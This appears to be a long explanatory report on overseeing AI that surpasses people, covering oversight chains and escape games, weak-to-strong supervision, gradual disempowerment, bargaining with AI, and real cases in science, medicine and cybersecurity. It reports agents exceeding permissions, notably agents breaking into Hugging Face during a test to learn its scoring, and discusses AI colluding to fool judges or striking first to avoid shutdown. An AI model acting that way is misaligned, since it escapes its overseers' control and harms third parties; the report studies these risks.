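A 400-point head start makes up for a 400-point deficit in ability, but it doesn't grow with the deficit. If the overseen system keeps improving and the overseer doesn't, the overseer will eventually lose on any task where ability still matters. Formal proofs are an exception because the checker is already almost perfect.

Many proposals for overseeing very capable systems rely on a chain, in which people use a trusted model to oversee a slightly stronger one and, once they trust the stronger model, use it to oversee the next. The whole process fails if any step fails. If the overall deficit is 400 points and the overseer has no head start, splitting oversight into two steps of 200 points lowers the chance of success from 9% to about 6%, because each step succeeds only 24% of the time. With a head start of 400 points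 at every step, using two steps raises the chance of success from 50% to about 58%. With the same head start and a deficit of 800 points, four steps work best but succeed only a third of the time.

Engels and colleagues had language models play four games against one another and used the results to calculate how well such chains of overseers would work. They assumed the strongest system was 400 points ahead of the first overseer in general ability.

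| Game | Overseer's task | Success rate of the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which side of an argument is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden enemy in a party game | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Prevent a simulated escape | 9.4% |

The rates fall further as the overseen system gets stronger. A judge who picks between two sides at random is right half the time, so even the best rate is less impressive than it looks. By comparison, American regulators want the chance of core damage at a nuclear reactor to be below one in 10,000 per year.

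These figures are weak evidence about real oversight. The overseers were AI models, not people with tools, and all the models are now old. Engels and colleagues measured general ability by ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the answer they prefer, and they acknowledge that this measure is imperfect. The hidden flaws were simpler than those in real attacks and often obvious to people. Role-playing an escape is very different from escaping. The debate game may overstate how well oversight works, because it assumed that the debaters would oppose each other, whereas two advanced systems might work together to fool the judge.

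A low detection rate can still be useful against repeated misconduct. An overseer who catches 10% of attempts has about an 88% chance of catching at least one of 20 independent attempts, and people can then investigate or withdraw the system. The same overseer offers little protection against a harm that requires only one attempt.

### Learning from a weaker teacher

If oversight after the fact is unreliable, it would help to train AI systems to behave well in the first place. But people have to supply the training signal, and on very difficult tasks their judgements will often be wrong. In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied this problem, known as *weak-to-strong supervision*, by letting a small AI model stand in for the human teacher. The teacher, about as capable as GPT-2 from 2019, labelled the answers to a set of questions, and the researchers trained GPT-4 on those labels,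 mistakes included. They then calculated

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{student's score} - \text{teacher's score}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher's score}}$$

where the ceiling is GPT-4's score after training on correct answers. If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half of the difference.

On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap between its weaker teacher's performance and what GPT-4 achieves when trained on correct labels. It recovered nearly 80% when it was also trained to favor its own confident answers. It could outperform its teacher because it had already learned most of what it needed from its earlier training, and the teacher's labels mainly had to show which task to do. But it recovered only about 10% when predicting which chatbot reply people would prefer, a task closer to teaching a system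 what people want.

The experiment left out two difficulties. The researchers had the correct answers and could see how much the student had recovered, which nobody could do on a task beyond all human ability. The student also had no incentive to mislead its teacher. A more capable student might learn to predict and repeat the teacher's mistakes, since that would match the labels best.

Debate can also help a weaker judge. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had two AI models argue for different answers to questions about a story that the judge couldn't read. Human judges picked the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without any help, and weaker AI judges improved from 48% to 76%. But the judges mainly lacked information, which quotations from the story could supply. Quotations alone won't be enough for a judge who can't follow an argument.

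AI supervisors may also share blind spots with the systems they supervise. Shashwat Goel and colleagues reported in 2025 that a strong model gains more from being taught by a weaker one when the two know different things, and that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable. If this trend continues, calculations that assume independent errors will overestimate the reliability of a chain of AI overseers.

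### Capability minus control

People can sometimes check work far beyond their own ability, so AI's lead over them is an imperfect guide to how well they can oversee it. Sienicki and Sienicki propose measuring the capability–control gap instead, which compares AI with society's capacity to control it. The Riemann proof extended AI's lead over mathematicians but did not widen the capability–control gap, because existing software could check the proof in a day. A company that dismisses half its reviewers, however, widens that gap even if its AI system stays the same. Sienicki and Sienicki also point out that even systems that surpass nobody can be hard to control when companies use them on a large scale. Li and colleagues report that by mid-August 2026, OpenAI's agents were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of its human staff. At such volumes, reviewers can run out of time even when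 each piece of work is easy to check.

Sienicki and Sienicki warn that a widening gap between capability and control doesn't prove that control is inadequate, because the safeguards may have had margin to spare. It also isn't always clear whether control is falling behind, since the gap can again widen in absolute terms while narrowing in relative terms. If capability rose from 10 to 100 on some scale while control rose from 8 to 90, the difference would grow from 2 to 10, but control would rise from 80% of capability to 90%.

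Still, a persistent difference in growth would eventually use up any safety margin. Li and colleagues include a simple model of a race between capability and oversight in which a fixed share of effort goes to oversight. In the model, how the ratio of oversight to capability behaves in the long run depends on the growth exponents, which describe how progress on each side speeds up or slows down as it accumulates. The size of the share helps determine that behavior only in one borderline case.

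Oversight can fall behind in this way without an intelligence explosion. For example, suppose capability grows with the square of time and oversight in proportion to time. Neither grows explosively, but the ratio of oversight to capability halves whenever the elapsed time doubles. If extra staff tripled oversight at every date, the ratio would take three times as long to fall to any given level. That delay could be very valuable, but the ratio would keep falling. To stop the fall, people would have to make oversight grow faster, perhaps by writing more formal specifications or using AI systems as checkers.

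All of this is theory, and Li and colleagues say their numerical results are not forecasts. Researchers can't apply the race to real AI systems because they have no way to measure oversight.

Li and colleagues also model a fixed delay before each improvement can contribute to further research. A compulsory safety review would impose such a delay if developers could neither skip nor shorten it. In their model, any fixed delay prevents capability from becoming infinite in a finite time, but progress can still accelerate. With their illustrative values, each review period would eventually contain about 39% more doublings of capability than the one before, so reviewers would have more to check in the same amount of time.

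## Whether people keep their influence when AI does the work better

People could lose influence even if every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted and reviewers caught every mistake. Employers listen to workers partly because they need them, and governments listen to citizens partly because they need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI systems could do all of that work better and more cheaply, people might still live comfortably and even vote, but have much less say in what happens.

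People's influence depends heavily on whether anyone would still pay for human work. The usual reason for optimism is *comparative advantage*, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything.

### Trading with someone who is better at everything

Suppose an AI system with robots can produce 100 engineering designs or do 20 safety inspections in an hour, while a person can produce 1 design or do 2 inspections. The system is 100 times as productive as the person at designing but only 10 times as productive at inspecting. If the person spends an hour on inspections, the system's owner saves six minutes of AI time, which is enough for 10 more designs. The owner can give the person 4 of those and keep 6. Working alone, the person would have made only 1 design in that hour, so both of them gain.

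The trade pays because AI time is scarce. Six minutes of it are valuable only if the owner has more designs to make and no idle machine to make them. Say an hour of AI capacity rents for \$500. The person's hour replaces a tenth of that, so an employer would pay up to \$50 for it. If companies then build so many data centres and robots that the rent falls to \$5, the same hour of human work is worth at most 50 cents. In general,

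$$w \le p \times h$$

where $w$ is the hourly wage for a task, $p$ is the rent for an hour of AI capacity and $h$ is the number of AI hours needed to do what a person does in one. Better AI lowers $h$, and more hardware lowers $p$. Once an AI system can do an hour's work for 50 cents, a person can't charge much more for that hour, unless the customer specifically wants a person.

Comparative advantage still holds if people earn only 50 cents an hour, but few could live on that. *Why I'm worried about job loss* points out that the principle can't be used to predict wages, the number of jobs or who will get the gains. The economics writer Noah Smith popularised the optimistic case in his 2024 post *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, which many readers took as a promise of well-paid work for everyone. When he reposted it two years later, he stressed that he had only called this possible.

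### When wages hold up

Wages can stay high if AI capacity remains scarce and valuable, and if people don't use up the resource that limits it. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* argues that people stay in work because AI is limited by computing power while people are limited by time. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) explains why it matters which resource is scarce. People don't need computer chips to live, so an AI system that is short of chips could gain by hiring people to maintain its servers. But people need energy. Someone who works eight hours a day needs about 300 watt-hours of food energy for each hour worked. If an AI system can do the same work with 30 watt-hours and energy is the scarce resource, hiring the person wastes energy.

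Some essential work may also stay expensive to automate. In a model by the economist Pascual Restrepo, AI eventually does all the work that growth depends on, and wages settle at the cost of the computing power that would replace the worker. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) changes one assumption by allowing physical tasks to need far more computing power than mental ones, as they have so far in robotics. If physical tasks need enough computing power relative to the amount available, people keep doing them for a long time, and labour keeps a positive share of national income. People would also keep jobs that the law reserves for them, or that customers prefer a person to do.

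Wages can rise while labour's share of income falls. If output grew a hundredfold while total wages doubled, workers would be twice as rich, but labour's share would fall from 60% to 1.2%. That would ease concerns about poverty but not about influence, because other people would decide how to use the remaining 98.8% of income.

### What payrolls show so far

Tao Lin, a researcher at Anthropic, personally expects that "pretty much all humans on Earth will become permanently unemployable", People Matters reports. He expects this to happen in stages because robots take time to build. Employment data show nothing on that scale yet.

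The most closely watched evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses American payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment grew by about 6% across the sample and by about 4% in the fifth of jobs most exposed to AI. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, it fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the less exposed ones. Employment of young workers in the more exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of young workers in the less exposed ones. This shortfall was 15% a year earlier, and experienced workers had no comparable shortfall.

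The decline is concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to automate tasks, and it came mostly from employers hiring fewer beginners. Base pay hardly changed, which is a little surprising if AI limits wages. Employers may find it easier to leave an entry-level job unfilled than to cut its pay.

Researchers disagree about the cause of the shortfall. The think tank EIG (2026) blames the sharpest rise in interest rates in four decades, which began the year ChatGPT came out. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the shortfall kept growing long after rates peaked, and that it remains when they control for each occupation's exposure to interest rates. But they also found that it shrinks when they account for education, that some of it began before ChatGPT, and that it is larger in their sample than in national surveys. They don't claim to have shown that AI caused it.

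According to the Stanford institute SIEPR, other studies in the US and UK have also found weaker hiring of young people in jobs exposed to AI. Some studies have found little effect, including two summarised by Digital Applied (2026), a company that sells AI services. In a study by Anthropic, unemployment differed only slightly, and not significantly, between exposed and unexposed workers, and an International Monetary Fund analysis of Denmark reached a similar conclusion. These results are compatible with Stanford's, since a problem confined to beginners in some occupations would barely change overall unemployment. AI has probably made it harder for some young people to start a career, but the data don't show that people in general are becoming unnecessary.

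### How people could become unnecessary

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well largely because they can't run without them. This dependence is easy to overlook because it has always existed. If AI replaces people in nearly all their roles, votes and consumer choices will have to keep these institutions serving people without it, and they may not be strong enough.

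Firms make what people want because people have money, and people have money mainly because firms need their work. Consumer spending accounts for about 70% of American output, and about 60% of output goes to labour. A firm that keeps people in charge of pricing or purchasing may lose to a rival that hands these decisions to AI. Employers also have to pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules for people but not for software. If students expect AI to take over accounting, fewer will train as accountants, which makes that outcome more likely. *Who's in Charge* (2026) adds an intermediate step in which people who let AI make most of their decisions outcompete those who work without it.

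As wages become a smaller part of the economy, firms can earn more by supplying one another's AI systems than by supplying households. Kulveit and colleagues call it *relative disempowerment* when people are prosperous but control a shrinking share of the economy, and *absolute disempowerment* when AI-run firms outbid people for land and energy until they struggle to afford necessities. Rising wages wouldn't rule out either outcome. In one simple model from Kulveit and colleagues, wages grow at first and then collapse before AI has taken over every task.

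Culture also depends on people, because ideas have needed human minds to spread. A belief that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. If AI systems write, select and read most of what circulates, harmful ideas could survive even after ruining the people who hold them. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts became training data, and later models from other companies could adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting. This is only a weak example of culture spreading without people, since Sydney did little harm and people did much of the spreading.

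States depend on people for taxes, administration and force. Even a dictator needs police officers who will obey, and they may refuse to shoot at a crowd that includes their relatives. AI-controlled weapons and surveillance could remove that check. Tax revenue from AI companies could also make a government depend less on educated and productive citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to a *rentier state*, which gets most of its income from sources such as oil and can give its people less attention.

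Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on one of these systems to correct another, as people usually hope to do, moves the burden from one to the other. If the state taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, for instance, citizens would depend on the state for their living while the state no longer depended on them for revenue. Companies that profit from automation could spend some of their profits on lobbying and advertising against limits on it. A country that restricted AI anyway might fall behind countries that didn't, and eventually have to drop its restrictions.

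People could lose their influence even if no individual AI system is misaligned. AI also doesn't have to surpass the best people at anything, because a system can replace an ordinary employee by doing the job as well for much less money. As AI's lead grows, replacement becomes more attractive, because the most an employer would pay a person falls and keeping a person involved costs more.

### Votes, laws and owners

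Votes and property don't depend on productivity. Pensioners do no paid work, but their votes count as much as workers' votes, and politicians in many countries compete for them. People can own shares without being good at a job, and a public fund could give every citizen a stake in AI companies. Unlike the working horses that engines replaced, people can vote, own shares and hire lawyers. Owners can also use AI for other people's benefit, as philanthropists do with money. *How to Count AIs* (2026) observes that the returns from automation have to flow somewhere, and regards many of the safeguards against disempowerment as political.

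One reply is that rights need enforcement. Pensioners are safe partly because the government still needs the goodwill of workers who expect to retire. If nobody worked, and a small group controlled the AI systems that ran the police and the courts, everyone else's rights would depend on that group's restraint. Sienicki and Sienicki note that people could keep formal authority after losing effective influence. For example, a government might be elected to reverse automation and find that nobody still knew how to run the ministries without it.

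Competition also limits what generous owners can do. Suppose two investment funds start at the same size and earn 20% a year. One reinvests everything, while the other gives away half its earnings and grows by 10%. After 20 years, the generous fund has 15% of their combined wealth. Ownership may also lose its value. Kulveit and colleagues cite the writer Beren Millidge, who points out that England's landed aristocracy began the industrial revolution with most of the wealth and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

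But the generous fund has grown to almost seven times its starting size, so it has lost relative influence without becoming poor. A tax that applied to both funds would remove the other fund's advantage. Governments can impose such taxes at home, but would need treaties to stop companies moving abroad.

The history of oil states supports both sides. Many have paid their citizens well but given them little say in government. Norway, however, was a democracy long before it found oil in 1969, and it has remained one. This suggests that institutions are more likely to survive if they are strong before the money arrives. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) similarly urges governments to tax AI before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens.

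The argument for gradual disempowerment describes the pressures well but is less convincing about where they lead. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026) points out that such scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress. If robots stayed expensive, for example, physical workers would keep some bargaining power. Sienicki and Sienicki add that dependence doesn't necessarily lead to disempowerment, and that a loss of influence is permanent only if people have no realistic way to regain it. Kulveit and colleagues think intervention is still possible and suggest measuring the change as it happens, for instance by tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. Such measures would be a far better guide than benchmarks to whether people were losing influence.

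### Bargaining with AI systems

The discussion so far assumes that AI systems belong to people and do as they are told. If some of them had goals of their own, people's safety might depend on whether peace served those goals better than conflict.

Katja Grace (2023) thinks people don't trade with ants because we can't tell them what we want or what we would pay. She is responding to pessimists, who sometimes say that a superintelligence wouldn't trade with people because people don't trade with ants. Ants could do work that we would pay for. A colony of a million eats about 2 kilograms of food a day, which would cost about \$3 if the food were sugar, and she guesses that for \$5 a day the colony could keep the floor of a small cafeteria clean. Ants could also inspect pipes and repair cracks that people can't reach. AI systems can talk to us, so the communication problem wouldn't apply.

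Grace concedes that people might one day be less useful to AI than ants could be to us, since ants can do things that we can't. She argues that someone with no useful skills can still be worth paying to get out of the way. But being able to communicate doesn't guarantee a fair deal, because slave owners could talk to the people they enslaved and still chose force.

Salib and Goldstein propose legal rights as a way to make trade more attractive than force. Under present law, an AI company can shut down or reprogram a misaligned system whenever it likes, so a system capable of resisting would have a reason to strike first. They give each outcome an illustrative value:

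| | AI attacks | AI holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **People attack** | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| **People hold back** | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

People and the AI each get more by attacking, whatever the other does. So both attack and get 1,000 each, though they could have had 3,000 each if neither attacked. A promise not to attack is useless because nobody would be left to enforce it. Giving AI systems a right not to be shut down doesn't help much either, since they would expect people to withdraw it once it became inconvenient.

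Salib and Goldstein would instead give AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. An AI might sell a vaccine formula in exchange for computing time, and a court could enforce the deal. If each exchange is worth 3 units to each side, peace is worth more than a successful attack after 1,667 exchanges. Some evidence suggests that trade promotes peace among people. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have had less religious violence, and Israelis were more likely to vote for peace after researchers gave them Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade.

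The result depends on patience. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting (giving later gains less weight) and say that including it would generally just require more exchanges. But if each exchange carries a 0.1% risk that trade will end for some other reason, the expected total from trading is only 3/0.001 = 3,000, and attacking for 5,000 is better however long the two sides are prepared to trade. Even without discounting, mutual attack remains a stable outcome, because a side that expects an attack does best to attack too. They acknowledge this and hope that legal rights would signal peaceful intentions.

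Many people would consider such rights dangerous. *Thanks to Rights-Balancing, We Don't Need to Choose* quotes the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, who warns that giving AI systems rights "would mean we're not allowed to shut them down". Kulveit and colleagues suggest restricting AI ownership of assets, because an AI system that can grow rich through honest trade can also displace people that way. Salib and Goldstein would forbid AI systems to use their wealth to increase their ability to harm people. They also oppose giving AI systems rights to privacy, to improve themselves or to copy themselves freely.

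A growing AI lead also reduces the share people can expect from a bargain. Salib and Goldstein describe a war in which each side has a 50% chance of winning and the fighting destroys 20% of all resources. Each side can expect 40% from fighting, so both prefer any peaceful split that gives them more than that. If the AI side's chance of winning rises to 95%, it can expect 76% from fighting and people only 4%. Peace still benefits both sides, but only if people accept less than 24%. If the AI side could win for certain without destroying anything, it would gain nothing by leaving people a share unless it needed their work or cared about them.

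## What has happened where AI already surpasses people

In several fields, AI systems have outperformed people, or the best tools people had built, for long enough that some of the effects are on record. In science and medicine, most of the recorded effects are benefits. In computer security, criminals have used AI to steal hundreds of thousands of card numbers, and AI agents have broken into real companies during tests. The size of AI's lead explains little of the difference between these fields.

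### Proteins and weather

A protein is a chain of small molecules that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Finding one shape in a laboratory can take months or years. In 2020 Google DeepMind entered AlphaFold 2, an AI system, in a contest to predict shapes that laboratories had found but not yet published. AlphaFold 2 reached a median score of 92.4 out of 100, and the organisers regarded a score of about 90 as comparable to experimental results. DeepMind later released predictions for more than 200 million proteins, about a thousand times as many as laboratories had worked out in half a century.

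People can't work out a protein's structure unaided, so AlphaFold is best compared with laboratory experiments. It is much faster and cheaper than they are, but not more accurate. In 2023 Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues checked its predictions against experimental data. Even the most confident predictions had about twice the error of a good experimental structure, and about 10% of those had local errors too large for use in drug design.

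A predicted protein shape has no effect until a chemist chooses to use it, makes a compound and tests it. A wrong prediction usually shows up as a compound that doesn't work. Software that designs new proteins is easier to misuse. In 2025 researchers at Microsoft reported that such software could alter dangerous proteins enough to get past the screening at companies that make DNA to order. They warned the companies, whose improved screening then caught most of the designs. Anyone who wants to make a designed protein still needs its DNA, so screening DNA orders is a way to block misuse.

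AI weather models learn from decades of past weather instead of simulating the physics of the atmosphere. In December 2024 DeepMind reported that its model GenCast had beaten the leading physics-based system, run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, on 97% of 1,320 measures. The centre has run its own AI model alongside that system since February 2025. In the summer of 2025, India's agriculture ministry sent forecasts of the monsoon's arrival, based partly on AI models, to about 38 million farmers, who can lose their seed if they plant before the rains have really started.

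Forecast errors are easy to see because forecasts can be checked against the actual weather within days. But an average can hide the errors that matter most. Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues found in 2025 that the physics-based system did better than AI models on record-breaking heat, cold and wind, which the AI models tended to underestimate. This is expected, since their training data contain nothing as extreme as a new record. A weather service that dropped its physics-based system because of the average scores would get worse forecasts of the extremes that can cause disasters.

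### Medicine

The best evidence of benefit to patients comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden, where researchers randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to screening with or without AI. Normally two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score, and high-risk mammograms went to two radiologists and the rest to one. Screening with AI detected 29% more cancers and required 44% fewer readings by radiologists.

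Detecting more cancers isn't always good for patients, because some would never have caused trouble. For the final results, published in *The Lancet* in early 2026, the researchers therefore counted the cancers found between screenings, many of which a better reading might have caught. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a reduction of 12%, but the true effect could be anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had set out to show that screening with AI was not appreciably worse, and they did. They have not shown that it saves lives, which would take much longer.

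The software could be useful without being better than a radiologist, because it determined where radiologists should spend their time. A study of 39,849 patient visits at clinics in Nairobi tested a similar arrangement. Clinicians made their own decisions while an OpenAI model checked their notes and flagged possible mistakes. Doctors who later reviewed the cases judged that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer errors in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment. In the AI group, 3.8% of patients told the clinics they didn't feel better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. OpenAI helped run the study, so an independent replication would be valuable.

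AI can also be far more capable than people at a task without helping them do it. In a trial published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, Andrew Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 members of the British public descriptions of medical problems. Language models working alone named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People who used the same models did so in fewer than 35%, no better than people who looked things up in their usual way. Users often left out important details or failed to pick the right suggestion from several. The models were from 2024 and newer ones may ask better questions, but a model's exam results don't show how much it will help patients.

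In treatment, AI has mostly sped up the stages of drug development before human trials. Insilico Medicine used it to choose the biological target for rentosertib, a drug for a fatal lung-scarring disease, and to design the molecule. In a 12-week trial with 71 patients, published in 2025, lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres at the highest dose and fell by 20 in the placebo group. The trial was small and mainly tested safety. Larger trials will take years however quickly AI designs the next molecule, which broadly fits Luuk's argument about slow physical tests.

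### Breaking into simulated networks

A *cyber range* is a simulated computer network for studying attacks. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests leading models, built one that takes 32 steps to complete and estimated that a human expert would need 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. On average, it completed 22 steps. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later version had succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. The network had no active defenders, and the test did not penalize models for setting off alarms.

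AISI then spent five months building a harder range called Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would get through it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two models had solved it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had built a route to success into its first range but not into this one, so the models had to find weaknesses that AISI hadn't planted.

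It is hard to say how far ahead of people this puts the models, because the 20-hour figure for the first range doesn't show how many experts would have succeeded. Their price advantage is clearer. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a typical successful run of GPT-6.2 Astra cost \$168. At \$100 an hour, that would buy less than two hours of a specialist's time.

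AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and Zero Energy had automatic protection but no security staff to respond to an attack. A set-up error also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's computer security authority, warned against reading the results as proof that AI "can reliably compromise any hardened organization today". But he thinks the simulated network may have been more secure than many real ones. AISI regards the results as a minimum, since a larger budget or a human partner could improve them.

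Defenders can use the same skills. In August 2025 the American defence research agency DARPA held the final of a contest for AI systems that repair software. The systems found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted and fixed 61%, at an average cost of about \$152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. In May 2026 AISI noted that defenders were reporting significant advances in using the latest models to find weaknesses.

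Whether attackers or defenders gain more depends largely on how fast repairs reach vulnerable machines. If both sides find a flaw on Monday, a criminal may be able to exploit it the same day, while a hospital may wait weeks to update its equipment. Haigh advises organisations to deal with weaknesses within hours rather than days. Sayash Kapoor, whose views Mediafax relayed from *WIRED*, expects attackers to have a temporary advantage over the next few years because defences take time to adapt. Data thefts during that period could still be expensive for the victims.

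### The attacks of autumn 2026

In November the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) warned that since at least August criminals had been using ARTEX, an AI tool its developer had released for authorised security tests. In one campaign against South Korean financial firms, attackers took personal information on about 67,000 people. In some break-ins, attackers gained privileged access less than three hours after choosing the target. The FBI also linked ARTEX to an attack that targeted more than 2,250 organisations, but IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* points out that this figure counts attempts to gain access, not confirmed breaches.

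Several other operations came to light within a few weeks of each other:

- The security company Gambit found that one attacker had planted card-stealing code on at least 119 websites and obtained more than 600,000 valid card numbers from two companies, as ORIGO's *AI-támadás* (2026) relays from Bleeping Computer. Gambit put the AI costs at 12,000 to 18,000 dollars, so each card number cost the attacker 3 cents at most.

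- Reuters reported that a single hacker had sent AI agents against more than 1,200 websites with instructions of fewer than 100 characters, according to Albeu's *AI agents attacked more than 1,200 websites*. The agents got into the sites of over 100 companies for about \$5,000 in total, but Reuters couldn't establish whether they had taken any data.

- A ransomware group encrypted 37 machines belonging to a group of British schools in September. Investigators concluded that a person had set the goals and an AI model had done the routine work, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *3AM Ransomware Used Human-AI Hybrid Tactics in UK School Estate Compromise*.

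- Google attributed what it called the first fully automated AI cyberattack to Russian-speaking hackers, as Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, reports. The targets were French media, entertainment and education websites, according to Інше ТВ's *У Google заявили про першу в історії повністю автоматизовану кібератаку* (2026). Whether it was really the first depends on how much human involvement "fully automated" allows, since the hacker in the Reuters case had also done very little.

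These attacks are real harms, but they aren't good evidence that surpassing the best people makes AI dangerous. The FBI found that attackers mostly ran ARTEX with DeepSeek's Flash models, which are cheap and readily help with anything that looks like a security test. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*, the NCSC said that the attackers exploited weaknesses that were not new, and that the tools gave them no ability that ordinary attackers lacked. It said AI had made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent.

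Lower costs make more targets worth attacking. In the Reuters case, a successful break-in took the agents about 23 hours and cost about \$50. A human hacker working the same hours at \$50 an hour would have cost \$1,150. At that price, a thief who expected to make \$200 from a website would have lost money by attacking it, but with the agents the attack would be profitable.

Snorre Fagerland, the researcher who uncovered the operation, would probably disagree that AI only saves labour. He says that some of the weaknesses the agents found were hard to find and that "this isn't the work of amateur hackers". The NCSC's description can still be right, because a skilled criminal could have found them too. But doing this kind of damage used to require that skill, and the person giving the instructions may no longer need it, so the relevant gap here is between the AI system and the person using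 it.

Neglected security also made the attacks easier. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* reports that the head of the NCSC blames years of failure to take even basic precautions. Google and the FBI both found that the AI tools leave obvious traces. A company that watches its network closely therefore has a good chance of noticing such an attack, though it may not be able to respond in time.

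### What novices could do in a laboratory

Nobody is known to have caused a biological catastrophe with AI's help, but AI has outscored specialists on a written test of practical virology knowledge, which Jasper Götting and colleagues ran in 2025. OpenAI's model o3 scored 43.8%, while expert virologists averaged 22.1%, even though they answered only questions in their own specialities and could use the internet.

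*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a laboratory trial conducted in the summer of 2025. Researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with either language models and the internet or the internet alone. The participants attempted a series of tasks that together resembled part of a virologist's work. Only four people (5.2%) in the group with AI completed the core sequence, compared with five (6.6%) in the group without it.

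The result shows that AI did not turn many novices into competent virologists, but AI may still have had an effect. If AI had doubled the chance of completing the sequence, from 6.6% to about 13%, a trial of this size would have missed the difference about seven times in ten. The AI group did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks, and the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They also found signs that people with AI got further before they failed.

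The more important limitation now is that the participants used models from mid-2025, and much stronger ones were available by the end of 2026. On the cyber ranges, models went from failing every time to never failing in one generation. Laboratory work may not change as abruptly, because a novice still has to handle the equipment, but nobody has published a comparable trial with 2026 models.

Opinions differ on how much protection the need for practical skill will provide. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, says that a lack of know-how, practical connections and experimentation, rather than of intelligence, now keeps models from greatly surpassing people in every field (Raj, 2026, *Superintelligence is arriving*). This fits the trial well, but Wang expects AI to vastly outperform the best people soon, because companies are already working on what is missing. Steph Guerra, a biologist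 at the research organisation RAND, worries that tools for planning experiments could reduce the time and expertise someone would need to do harm, and the results of a trial from 2025 don't rule that out.

### Agents that exceeded their permissions

In the criminal attacks, the AI systems did what their users wanted, but in other cases they did things nobody had asked for. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while taking a cybersecurity test. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during tests it had configured badly. Meta has disclosed a case of its agents exceeding their permissions, and Google has made a similar disclosure.

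Bad configuration explains part of this. A model instructed to attack a practice network can do real damage if somebody has left the network connected to the outside world, even if the model's goals are what its developer intended. But such mistakes are hard to avoid, so a safety plan that depends on avoiding all of them is a poor one. AISI built Zero Energy with a specialist security company and asked the NCSC to review the design, but the models still found and used an error in it.

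Goals mattered too, at least in the Hugging Face case. METR, which investigated the breach, concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test was scored. They apparently did not want to harm Hugging Face. But OpenAI wanted them to do the test, and breaking into another company to learn about the scoring conflicted with that. The agents were therefore misaligned, though modestly and in a familiar way, like students who steal an exam paper without being hostile to the school.

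Capability was also necessary, because a weaker model with the same goals in the same faulty environment would probably have failed to get in. Removing any one of the three causes might have prevented the breach, so it makes little sense to attribute a percentage of it to capability. Growing capability made the other two causes more dangerous, so that a careless network setting that did no harm in 2023 could lead to a break-in by 2026.

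The attack didn't require agents better than the best human hackers. Their number may have mattered more. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, and few criminal groups could put 700 people on one target. OpenAI's staff were also slow to see what was happening. The attack took place from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face made the breach public on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't establish until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. Faster monitoring could have shortened that delay without making the agents less capable.

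### Which leads did harm

| Field | AI's lead over people | What the system can act on | Who could misuse it | How errors show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein structure | Very large in speed, none in accuracy | Nothing directly | Few people, who would need a laboratory | In the next experiment |
| Weather | Ahead of the best physics-based system, except on records | Nothing directly | Hardly anyone | Within days |
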